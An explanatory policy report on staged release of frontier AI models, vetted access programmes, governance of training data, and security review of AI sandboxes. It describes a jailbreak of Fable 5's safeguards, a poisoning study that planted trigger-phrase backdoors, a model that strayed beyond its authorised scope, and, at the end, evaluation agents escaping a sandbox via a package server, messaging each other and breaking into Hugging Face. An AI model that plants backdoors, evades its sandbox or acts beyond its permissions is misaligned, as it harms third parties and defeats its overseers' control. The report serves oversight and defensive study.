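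On June 2, Anthropic also expanded Project Glasswing from about 50 organisations to about 200. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The new partners, in more than 15 countries, would have to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people.

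These figures are good evidence that access was useful, but they don't show whether the first 50 partners kept their accounts secure and stayed within the permitted uses. One would want to know that before quadrupling the group. OpenAI said in May that it would broaden access as identity checks, limits on approved use and misuse monitoring improved. That condition is sensible, but without a measure of improvement, outsiders can't tell when OpenAI has met it.

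OpenAI's April action plan, as described by TechInformed, calls for the company to respond to detected abuse with stricter blocking, lower quotas, renewed identity checks, a move to a lower tier, or removal. The plan also increases users' obligations as the model becomes more capable or permissive.

### The restrictions of June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9. Claude Fable 5 was available to the public with strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was limited to a small number of Glasswing partners. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that public access to Mythos-like abilities would require highly robust safeguards, which, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built.

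To support the public release, Anthropic cited thousands of hours of testing by its own staff, the US government, AISI and private organisations. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of harmful tasks. This evidence was more relevant to public access than a count of repaired flaws, because the testers attacked the safeguards that would apply to public users. It is unclear which result persuaded Anthropic, within a week of its earlier statement, that the safeguards were good enough.

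On June 12, the US government used its export control powers to issue an order to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

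The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. But the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* reports that Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an Amazon analysis and told reporters he had found no risk beyond that of other public models.

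The order restricted access by nationality, but the reported problem was a weakness in the safeguards, which an American could have exploited just as easily. The order therefore didn't fit the problem very well, unless officials had concerns they didn't disclose.

On June 26, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, while Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but its risk depended on its users, who were few and all known to Anthropic. A bypass of Fable 5's safeguards matters mainly when strangers can use the model.

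The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic gave three main pieces of evidence to support the return. A new classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Researchers at CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extremely strong. The comparison with other models suggested that the technique added little to what people could already do. The 99% figure covers only that technique, so it shows that Anthropic had repaired the known problem but is little evidence of how many others remain. However, the new classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

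According to 9to5Mac, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed an export licence after it had agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future releases. Separately, Anthropic and several partners began drafting a scale that rates the severity of a jailbreak by how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. Such a scale could have been useful on June 12, when Anthropic and the government had no shared way to decide whether the bypass justified withdrawing a product from the public.

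OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went through a government check before its release. An executive order of June 2 had set out voluntary federal vetting of the most advanced models, but officials hadn't finished the details when OpenAI announced the model on June 26. At the administration's request, OpenAI limited it to roughly 20 customers, whom it didn't name. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) describes them as approved by the administration. OpenAI, quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off*, said it had shared their participation with the government, which leaves open who chose them.

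OpenAI said that Sol didn't cross the company's risk threshold, but that combining it with other tools might create unforeseen risks. It planned to continue testing during the preview. Quartz (2026) reports that the public release followed on July 9, after the administration approved it. Federal agencies evaluated the model during the 13-day preview, so the preview was probably more than a delay, but it isn't clear what they needed to find before they would approve the release, or whether anything the 20 customers did affected the decision. OpenAI called the preview a short-term step and argued that government control of access should not become the long-term default.

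### Access since the summer

Since October 6, Anthropic has chosen users for its less restricted models through an application process with three tiers. The main rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) are as follows.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Testing critical systems such as power grids |
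| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Checks | Identity or business verification, multi-factor login | Evidence of the team's work, background checks, company-controlled devices | The same security controls and more, proof of authority to test such systems, review with the US government |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

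Glasswing members move to Specialized Access. All tiers prohibit extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that cause physical damage. An organisation needs separate approval to use the models in work for its customers. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. In the two higher tiers, if an organisation using Anthropic's own developer platform exceeds its limit on users, all its workspaces automatically lose access until it is back within the limit.

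The programme is very specific about two of the four parts, who enters and what they may do. Data retention gives Anthropic something to measure, at least for most customers. An organisation moves up a tier mainly by showing credentials and a need for higher access. That may be reasonable for a permanent system of permissions, but the tiers aren't a staged release, because nothing that happens in Defense Access has to lead to a wider release or stop one.

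Anthropic has released Mythos 5.2 to vetted cybersecurity and life science users. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit it in risky areas. On a test of scientific research tasks, those safeguards lowered Fable 5.2's score by less than one percentage point, so most users may lose little by using the safer version.

OpenAI similarly divided access to GPT-6 Astra. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company classified Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations, with paying users to follow. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) says the company plans to offer less restrictive safeguards to more defenders through its Daybreak programme.

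OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October as planned. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal safety tests. This is the clearest case in 2026 of test results stopping the next stage of a release. Stricter user vetting wouldn't have solved the problem, because a model that exceeds its instructions can do so for an honest user too.

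### Objections to vetted access

The early lists of vetted users support the complaint that vetting favours large firms. On April 16, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 participants, most of them large companies such as Bank of America, Cisco and Oracle. Five of the 17 were also named partners of Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and large companies can usually afford more lobbying than small ones.

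It makes sense to begin with some large firms because a repair to a widely used operating system protects everyone who installs it, but such a repair doesn't help a water company with a fault in its own network. OpenAI's action plan would reach small operators through managed security providers and other intermediaries. TechInformed points out that this moves some of the oversight to the intermediaries, and that attackers already abuse the remote management tools these providers use. Anthropic now lets individuals apply for its lowest tier, and a small testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access if it has at least two certified testers, a year-old business registration, public information about its services and proof of recent work. The complaint is therefore weaker than it was in April, though the paperwork is still easier for a firm with a compliance department.

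**Selection can be opaque.** When the government restricted GPT-5.6 Sol, Representative Lori Trahan objected that it was choosing companies one by one with "No law. No process. No oversight." The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes similar uncertainty about the administration's "trusted partner" programme. A developer may have reason to keep its users' names private, because thieves could use a list of people with permissive accounts, but this doesn't justify keeping the selection criteria private.

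*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board should choose who gets early access. The board would look for a wide range of users. Even when the criteria for access are published, an auditor whose access depends on the developer may hesitate to report embarrassing results. A board would solve this problem because the developer couldn't punish the auditor by ending their access. The developer would still need a way to cut off a dangerous account quickly, so the board might review urgent removals afterwards.

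Staged release makes defenders wait for access. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. It also expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. If so, a defender who waits six months may get access no earlier than attackers do.

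Anthropic says that checking, reporting and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them, so giving Mythos to many more people could produce reports that nobody has time to handle. CyberScoop adds that defenders without Mythos still had Claude Security, a product based on a public model, which had helped to repair more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. This case for limiting access is strong for open-source projects with a few tired volunteers, but weaker for a company with idle security staff and code that only it can inspect.

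**Accounts can be stolen or misused.** OpenAI and Anthropic describe their precautions in much more detail than actual cases, so the rate of theft or misuse is hard to estimate. One unverified report, *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content*, claims that an approved user of Anthropic's earlier programme got output that the programme forbids. Agents can also take unsanctioned actions on an honest user's account, as in AISI's July tests.

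The precautions mostly limit how long a stolen login remains useful. Anthropic requires Defense Access users to replace API keys, the passwords that programs use, at least every seven days. From December 15, it will no longer accept long-lived keys in that tier. Monitoring is harder for some of the most security-conscious customers, because they don't want the developer to keep their data. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit permissive models where it couldn't see how people used them. Anthropic generally requires data retention, but customers who already have an exemption can keep it for internal work. This gives those customers more privacy but leaves Anthropic with fewer records for detecting a stolen account.

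**A small group may not reveal harms that appear at scale.** If serious misuse occurs on one account in 10,000, a stage with 200 accounts has only about a 2% chance of including at least one case. If a stage with 20 customers shows no misuse, the developer can rule out only rates above about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Both figures assume that the developer notices every case and that the next group resembles the first. The public doesn't resemble a group of vetted security firms, so testing with those firms provides even weaker evidence about a public release.

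A small group can provide better evidence if its members are trying to break the safeguards, since 20 skilled attackers will find more weaknesses than 20 ordinary customers. Even so, thousands of hours of testing on Fable 5 didn't prevent the bypass that reached the government within three days of the launch. Small stages are also good at revealing common problems, such as a filter that blocks half of a team's legitimate work. But if only one user in 10,000 misuses the model, a stage needs about 30,000 users to have a 95% chance of including at least one case.

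## Access to training data

Staged release and vetting control who can use a model, but its training data needs separate controls. Anyone who has downloaded a dataset can keep the copy after their permission ends, and Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out that nobody can recall high-risk biological data once it is on the open web. A trained model can also reproduce passages of its training data for people who never had access to it, or let them use abilities it learned from that data.

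### Permission to read, change and train

Read permission lets a person see records and usually copy them. The main harm is disclosure, such as a patient's genome reaching an employer. Write permission lets a person add, edit or delete records, which makes it possible to poison the data by planting examples that cause a model trained on them to misbehave. Training permission lets a person build or fine-tune a model with the data, which may give the model a dangerous capability.

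People can hold one of these permissions without the others. A clinic that sends in test results may add records without seeing anyone else's, and a team can train a model inside a secure facility and leave without a copy of the data. In practice, permissions don't always limit what people can do. Someone who can download a dataset can also train a model on it elsewhere, even if the agreement forbids it. Anyone can change a developer's training data without asking by publishing a web page that the developer's software later collects. If an approval simply grants "access", a later reviewer can't tell which of these harms the approver considered.

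### Reading: the NIH rules for genomic data

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) keeps many human genomes in controlled-access repositories. Researchers apply with a Data Access Request that names the people who will use the data, and agree to the terms of a Data Use Certification. Approved users may not share the data, or anything NIH counts as a "data derivative", with anyone else without NIH's written approval.

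NIH tightened its security terms for new and renewed agreements from January 25, 2025. Users must now follow NIST SP 800-171, a US government cybersecurity standard, whether or not NIH funds their work, according to guidance from the University of Maryland, Baltimore. Researchers who use an outside cloud provider must attest that its system complies. Institutions must also look for gaps in their systems and write a plan to close them (Lee, 2025). Developers who oversee repositories must report violations or unauthorised releases to NIH within 24 hours of learning of them and follow up within three business days, according to COGR's *Summary on Updates to NIH GDS Policy* (2024).

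These terms make theft less likely, but they don't settle what an honest user may do with a model trained on the data. NIH's notice of March 28, 2025, *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*, classifies generative models, including their parameters, as data derivatives. Approved users may train such models if NIH has approved that use, but they may share them only with collaborators who are also approved users, and they may not keep them after the project closes. To keep using its model, a team must renew the project. Researchers also may not paste controlled data into public AI tools, because that gives the data to an outside company.

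The restriction therefore applies to the model's weights as well as the data. A university that trains a generative model on these genomes can't publish it, even if the file contains no recognisable patient record. This hinders research, since outsiders can't examine the model or repeat the work without applying for access themselves. NIH intended the rule to hold until it issued further guidance, and in its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) it asked for ways to limit leakage while still encouraging innovation.

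NIH has since proposed a broader policy on which human data should be under controlled access. Besides genomes, the draft covers precise locations, biometric identifiers, individual clinical trial records and images of the face or head. According to the CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, institutions could share such data openly only if the participants' consent allows it and the risk is very low, or if the law requires it.

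### How much a trained model gives away

NIH's rule applies to every generative model trained on the controlled data, regardless of how much the model has memorised. In *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured memorisation in Evo 2, a model that writes DNA sequences. They gave its 7-billion-parameter version stretches of 300 or 500 DNA letters from plasmids (small pieces of DNA that bacteria carry) and from viruses that infect bacteria. For each stretch, they asked for up to 30 continuations of 5,000 letters and looked for groups of nearly identical ones, because a model that keeps producing the same long sequence may have memorised it. They chose candidate memorised sequences from the outputs alone, without using the weights or the training data.

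The 304 runs produced 888 groups, of which 85 (9.6%) matched at least 500 letters of training data almost exactly. Discarding repetitive sequences and those that matched several records left 22 cases. Related organisms share long stretches of DNA, so some of these matches could have come from close relatives of the sequence rather than from memorising the record itself. A check for near-identical relatives left 11 cases, and a stricter version left four, from only two regions of DNA.

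This is a small yield for a lot of computing. It is also a lower bound, because the researchers compared the outputs with only part of the training data, and an attacker with the weights would have more signals to use. The data were public and microbial, so the experiment doesn't show how easily a model trained on human genomes would reproduce one person's genome. An extraction test can prove that a model leaks training data, but a model that passes may still leak it. This is a fair argument for NIH's blanket rule until better tests exist.

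### Changing: how few documents it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a huge dataset dilutes a few malicious documents. For this joint study, researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The standard training set had about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and trained each configuration three times, for 72 models in all.

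Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to create a backdoor, so that the model would write normally until the phrase appeared and then produce gibberish. Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor because testers don't know which phrase to try.

Inserting 250 poisoned documents into the training data was enough to backdoor models of every size tested, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The smallest model needed about the same number, even though it was trained on less than a twentieth as much clean text.

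The researchers also poisoned the examples used for fine-tuning, with a more worrying result than gibberish. They taught Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse when the trigger followed the request. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo through its public API.

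The study by Souly and colleagues didn't show that an outsider could plant a backdoor that lasts into a finished commercial product. It didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first round of training survives the safety training that follows. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. The study also didn't test models above 13 billion parameters or more complex behaviour, such as an agent that sabotages a particular task. The researchers put the poisoned documents straight into the training set, so they didn't test whether a developer's filters would remove them.

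The result still matters for write permissions because it undermines percentage limits. Suppose a rule lets an outside contributor supply at most 0.1% of a dataset. With a million documents, the contributor may add 1,000, four times as many as this attack needed. With 100 million documents, the same rule allows 100,000. A data owner gets more protection from recording who made each change, checking contributions before they enter the training set, and keeping earlier versions to restore. The owner should also reopen the approval when a new contributor or an automatic feed is allowed to add records, even if the additions are tiny.

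### Training: leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can try to prevent a dangerous capability by removing the relevant text before training. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models on 550 billion tokens each, some with text about dangerous biology removed and some without. Their stricter filter removed every document containing two or more terms from a list, which came to about 8% of those in the main training phase. A more selective version, used in the final phase, sent any document that matched to a classifier, which kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

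The researchers measured "proxy" knowledge, facts related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. When the filtered models judged each possible answer separately, they did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall. The models also withstood an attacker's fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training withstood.

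These numbers make filtering look more protective than it is. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such fine-tuning run costs about $50 in rented computing, and that an attacker could undo the filtering for less than $100. They assume that the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think getting that text may be the real obstacle, because the creators of the dataset used in their attack spent over $200,000 on it and related datasets and tests.

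Filtering also fails if the model can look up the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, and the filtered models did well when given a scientific abstract containing each answer. A decision that relies on filtering therefore needs to be reassessed if the model later gets a search tool, although a person with the same tool could find the abstract too. If the developer hosts the model, it could connect the filtered model to a restricted database for trusted scientists only.

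The Evo 2 team similarly excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from the model's DNA training data, to "preempt the use of Evo for the development of bioweapons" (quoted in Euronews, 2026). *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting model did poorly at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans. Some of the same researchers had fine-tuned Evo 2 on such viruses, after which it got better at predicting viral sequences it hadn't seen and which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. Maiwald and colleagues note that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the exclusion, so the experiment can't show whether fine-tuning restored all of the lost ability or only part of it.

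Maiwald and colleagues closed that gap for protein models by training filtered and unfiltered versions themselves, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, and the rankings were compared with laboratory measurements. For the largest model, removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the average correlation (where 1 is perfect agreement) by 0.124 across 31 sets of viral measurements, but left it almost unchanged across 186 non-viral sets. The loss grew with model size, mainly because the unfiltered models improved faster as they got larger.

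Most of the average loss came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. For the family that includes influenza, the correlation fell by only 0.018. Even when a developer has removed "all viral data", a reviewer therefore can't assume that the model performs equally poorly on every virus, and should ask for a test on the viruses of concern.

Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the performance. For the largest model, the most expensive recovery took 12 to 20 hours on one advanced processor and cost $47 to $79, with a slight loss of performance on non-viral proteins. The removed proteins came from a public database, so an attacker could find them without much trouble. Filtering mostly hinders people who can't get the removed data. It offers little protection when that data is already public, but may offer a lot when laboratories haven't produced it yet.

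### Tiered controls on biological data

Bloomfield and colleagues want to control some of that future data before AI developers can get it. Their proposal, also set out in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). More than 100 researchers had already endorsed data controls in general around the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference on the safety of genetic engineering.

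| Level | Data, in brief | Main access control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is most biological data | None required |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | What lets animal viruses cross between species, survive outside a host or evade detection | Checked identity and hardware keys |
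| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that infect humans spread, cause severe illness or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of each use, inside a secure facility |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make potentially pandemic viruses worse than known natural strains | Advance screening and the strictest monitoring |

The secure facilities are "trusted research environments", which health researchers in England and elsewhere already use for patient records. Scientists send their code to the data, and only results that pass a check can leave. For the most hazardous data, Bloomfield and colleagues would also stop users from removing the weights of models they train there. Permission to train on data would therefore not include permission to read or copy it. They acknowledge that existing facilities haven't handled large AI training runs, which would need far more computing power.

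The rules would cover only new data but would apply to both private companies and government-funded scientists. An independent board would define the categories and revise them regularly. Researchers would classify their data before collecting it, get an answer by a guaranteed deadline and be able to appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues insist on the deadline and appeals because NIH committees can take months over requests for genetic data, and scientists have complained that some decisions look arbitrary.

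The benefit of the scheme depends on which data produces dangerous capabilities. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that measurements of what a virus does are especially important, but they say that some models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that the tiers would need revision if this approach works widely. Jaime Yassif of NTI, a security organisation, calls it an open question whether controls on human pathogens would be enough or would have to cover more of biology. The case for BDL-3 and BDL-4 seems stronger than for BDL-1, because a new viral sequence often resembles thousands that are already public, while new measurements of transmissibility may have no public substitute.

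Wider controls would also hinder science more. Open data lets researchers check each other's work and combine results from many laboratories, and vaccine developers would be among those most affected by BDL-3. Secure facilities are expensive, so Bloomfield and colleagues ask the US Congress to fund a shared one that small laboratories can use. Other countries would need similar rules, or the data would appear elsewhere. Without any scheme, however, each developer has to guess which data is risky. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, said on LinkedIn that there is no expert-backed guidance on which data poses meaningful risks, Euronews reports.

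Outbreaks are the hardest case for data restrictions. The proposal would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post that otherwise favors the idea, asks how this would have worked in January 2020. Scientists shared the first genome openly on January 10, and vaccine designers were using such data well before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. An expert panel would have had to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how serious the virus was. One answer is to lift them automatically when health authorities confirm that a new virus is spreading between people, and let the panel decide afterwards whether to restore any. This would release some dangerous data during false alarms, but waiting for a panel to convene could delay a vaccine.

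### A worked case

Suppose a network of 25 hospitals holds records of 20,000 patients who had the same viral infection. Each record includes the patient's genome, the genome of the virus and how ill the patient became. The network has approved the data for training a classifier. Doctors enter a new patient's details, and the classifier rates the patient's risk as low, medium or high. The classifier runs on the hospitals' own computers, and only named staff can use it.

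A university team now asks for the same data to train a model that generates human and viral sequences. It plans to publish the weights for other scientists to build on. The team is reputable, the data hasn't changed and the network has already approved the data for "AI research", so a hurried administrator might forward the files without a new review.

The earlier approval doesn't support this. The classifier's three risk levels reveal very little about any one patient, but a generative model could reproduce part of someone's genome. The new model might also learn which viral mutations are associated with severe illness, information that resembles BDL-3 data, whereas the classifier couldn't design anything. The classifier's users were hospital staff whose accounts the network could close, but anyone with a suitable computer could use the new model.

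The team also wants to add hospital admission dates from another dataset. The records already give each patient's year of birth, sex and hospital. With 80 birth years, there are 80 × 2 × 25 = 4,000 combinations, so five patients share each one on average. Adding the day of admission over a year gives 1.46 million combinations. If patients are spread evenly, nearly 99% of them would then be the only one with their combination, and anyone who knows when a neighbour went into hospital could find that neighbour's record. Linking the datasets makes patients easier to identify than they were in either one alone, and this risk deserves attention as governments combine their collections. For example, *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) proposes unified access across US federal biological repositories, although under a tiered framework.

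The network could have written the following conditions into its first approval.

| Change in | Reopens the approval | Doesn't reopen it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Generating sequences, or predicting something new, such as how easily a virus spreads | Retraining the same classifier on the same records |
| Recipient | Anyone outside the approved group, including people who would receive the weights | A new staff member in an approved role who passes the same checks |
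| Linkage | Adding data that could identify patients or that shows what viral mutations do | Adding the number of beds in each hospital |
| Output | Sequences, individual records or model weights | Risk levels, or totals that a checker has cleared |

The university's request meets all four conditions for reopening, though any one would be enough. If the human genomes came from an NIH repository, the team could share the weights only with other approved users under the March 2025 notice. If NIH's rules don't apply, the network has options besides granting or refusing the request. It could let the team train the full model in a secure facility and keep the weights there. It could also release a smaller dataset for the public model that leaves out the patients' genomes and the severity of their illness. Before publishing that model, the team would try to extract training records from it and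 compare it with one trained without the hospitals' data, to see whether the data had added a dangerous ability.

If the model stays in the facility, the network can enforce the same conditions later, for example when someone asks to combine the model with new laboratory measurements. It can't enforce them once the weights are public, so it has to consider such uses before agreeing to the release.

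## Security review, and what happens when steps are removed

Keeping a model inside a secure facility does little good if the facility has an open connection nobody knows about. Security reviewers look for such faults before and after a change takes effect. Several people usually share the work, which makes it slow, and a company in a hurry may remove a step. How much this weakens the review depends on what that step would have caught and the others would have missed.

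### Reviewing a change step by step

Suppose the company behind Larch, the hypothetical chemistry model, wants to test how well the model finds software flaws. Larch runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no internet access. The testers ask for a connection so that Larch can install software packages.

The review starts with a written request that gives the need, the users and the duration. From a request such as "Larch must install 40 packages during a six-week test", the reviewer can see what the access is for and look for a safer way to meet that need. "Larch needs internet access" is a poor request because it names only a solution.

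She then applies the principle of least privilege, giving each person or program only the permissions needed for its task. Access to forty packages doesn't require an internet connection, because the company could copy them to an internal server with no outside connection. Larch's login should let it read packages but not write files, and each test run should have its own login so that staff can cancel one without stopping the rest.

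A second person approves the change, so that one careless employee, or a thief using her account, can't open the connection alone. The second person should not be under pressure to meet the testers' deadline, and has to look at the actual settings. Someone who approves thirty requests a day by reading only their descriptions will miss any fault the descriptions leave out.

Next, an engineer checks the isolation by trying to reach outside addresses from within the sandbox. He also lists every service the sandbox can reach and finds out what each of those services can reach, since a sandbox without an internet connection may still reach the internet through a server that has one.

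The company also needs logs of who used the access and what Larch did with it. It should keep them where neither the testers nor Larch can alter them, and make a named person responsible for reading them within a set time. The connection expires after six weeks unless someone renews it, so that it doesn't stay open until somebody remembers to close it.

Finally, a periodic access review checks all permissions that are still open. It can find stale accounts as well as combinations of permissions that nobody approved as a whole. For example, one team may have connected the sandbox to a package server in March, and another may have connected that server to the internet in May, each for a good reason. OpenAI warns in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that security gaps often arise from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks.

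The steps depend on each other. If the requester doesn't state the need, the second person can't tell whether the permission is too wide. If permissions never expire, reviewers have many more to check at each periodic review.

### RAND's five security levels

A reviewer also needs to know how strong an attacker the system should withstand. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, proposes a five-level security scale for model weights. Each level describes the kind of attack that a developer could probably stop.

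| Level | Attack that the developer could probably stop | Rough budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur's attempt | $1,000 |
| 2 | A skilled professional's opportunistic attempt | $10,000 |
| 3 | An operation by a criminal group or an insider | $1 million |
| 4 | A standard operation by a leading state cyber agency | $10 million |
| 5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | $1 billion |

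RAND thought developers couldn't yet reach the fifth level and would need help from national security agencies to do so. Its advice for the lower levels included keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them.

Developers have since said more about their security targets than about the level they have reached. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended RAND levels for different capability thresholds, up to level 4 for models that could automate AI research. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it described more than 100 controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to weights, but said the standard didn't aim to stop the most sophisticated state attackers. Outsiders can't easily check what the companies report, and the reports go out of date. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* calls its description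 of the company's protections a "current snapshot".

RAND's scale concerns the theft of weights. A company could protect its weights well and still fail to contain a model running on its own computers, although some controls, such as limits on outgoing traffic, help with both.

### The cost of removing a check

Suppose three checks stand between a faulty change and a live system. The second person catches 80% of faults, the isolation test catches 70%, and a reader of the logs catches 50% early enough to prevent harm. If the checks are independent, meaning that a fault that gets past one is no more likely to get past the others, the share that passes all three is

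0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03, or 3%.

Without the isolation test, the chance that a faulty change gets through is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, or 10%. A company that makes 50 faulty changes a year would expect 1.5 to get through with all three checks and 5 without the isolation test.

Checks often fail together, though. Suppose 5% of faults escape every check for a shared reason. For example, all three reviewers may rely on the same network diagram, which leaves out a server. If the original catch rates apply to the other 95%, the shares become:

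- with all three checks, 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 7.85%
- without the isolation test, 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14.5%

The shared blind spot more than doubles the number of faults that pass all three checks. More checks of the same kind won't help much. A fourth that caught half of the remaining faults outside the blind spot would lower the share only from 7.85% to about 6.4%, and no number of such checks could bring it below 5%. A check that doesn't use the diagram, such as a program that tries to escape the sandbox by any route it can find, could get below that limit.

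Removing a check can also make no difference to how many faults get through. Suppose the second person would have caught every fault that the isolation test catches. The test still catches 70% of faults, but 10% get through with or without it. To find out whether a check is redundant in this way, the company can run all its checks on the same changes, even after one finds a fault, and record what each caught. A check that hasn't found anything for a year may be redundant, or it may be the only one that can detect a rare and serious fault. The company can plant harmless faults to help tell these cases apart.

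### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym on an unreleased research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol. AI agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, and OpenAI had switched off its usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Between July 11 and 13, some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, to look for solutions to their test problems.

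The sandboxes could reach an internal server that supplied software packages, and this server could reach the internet. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet through the server, and they also used it to leave messages for each other. OpenAI had assumed that agents could use it only to install packages.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings. The main warnings in OpenAI's technical report are as follows.

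| Date | What staff found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents leaving messages and using the internet without permission | The evaluations continued |
| June 27 | Responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server for messages and to move around the network | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the server | Staff took it offline and made repairs, and cyber evaluations resumed on July 7 |
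| July 19 | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | Staff began stopping ExploitGym runs and investigated |

Hugging Face discovered the attack on its own systems and announced it on July 16. The next day, OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected. On July 20, OpenAI connected the attack to its own investigation, partly because both companies had found the same stolen credentials. That was 55 days after agents first reached the internet through the package server, on May 26.

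Before the restart on July 7, responders had removed a shared login from new work, blocked the flaw they knew about and restricted what agents could ask the server to do. A day later, agents were back on the internet by another route. The repairs were sensible, but the sandbox could still reach a server with an outside connection, so its isolation depended on that server having no other serious flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the leaders responsible for the July 5 response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. They therefore decided on a restart without evidence that the company already had.

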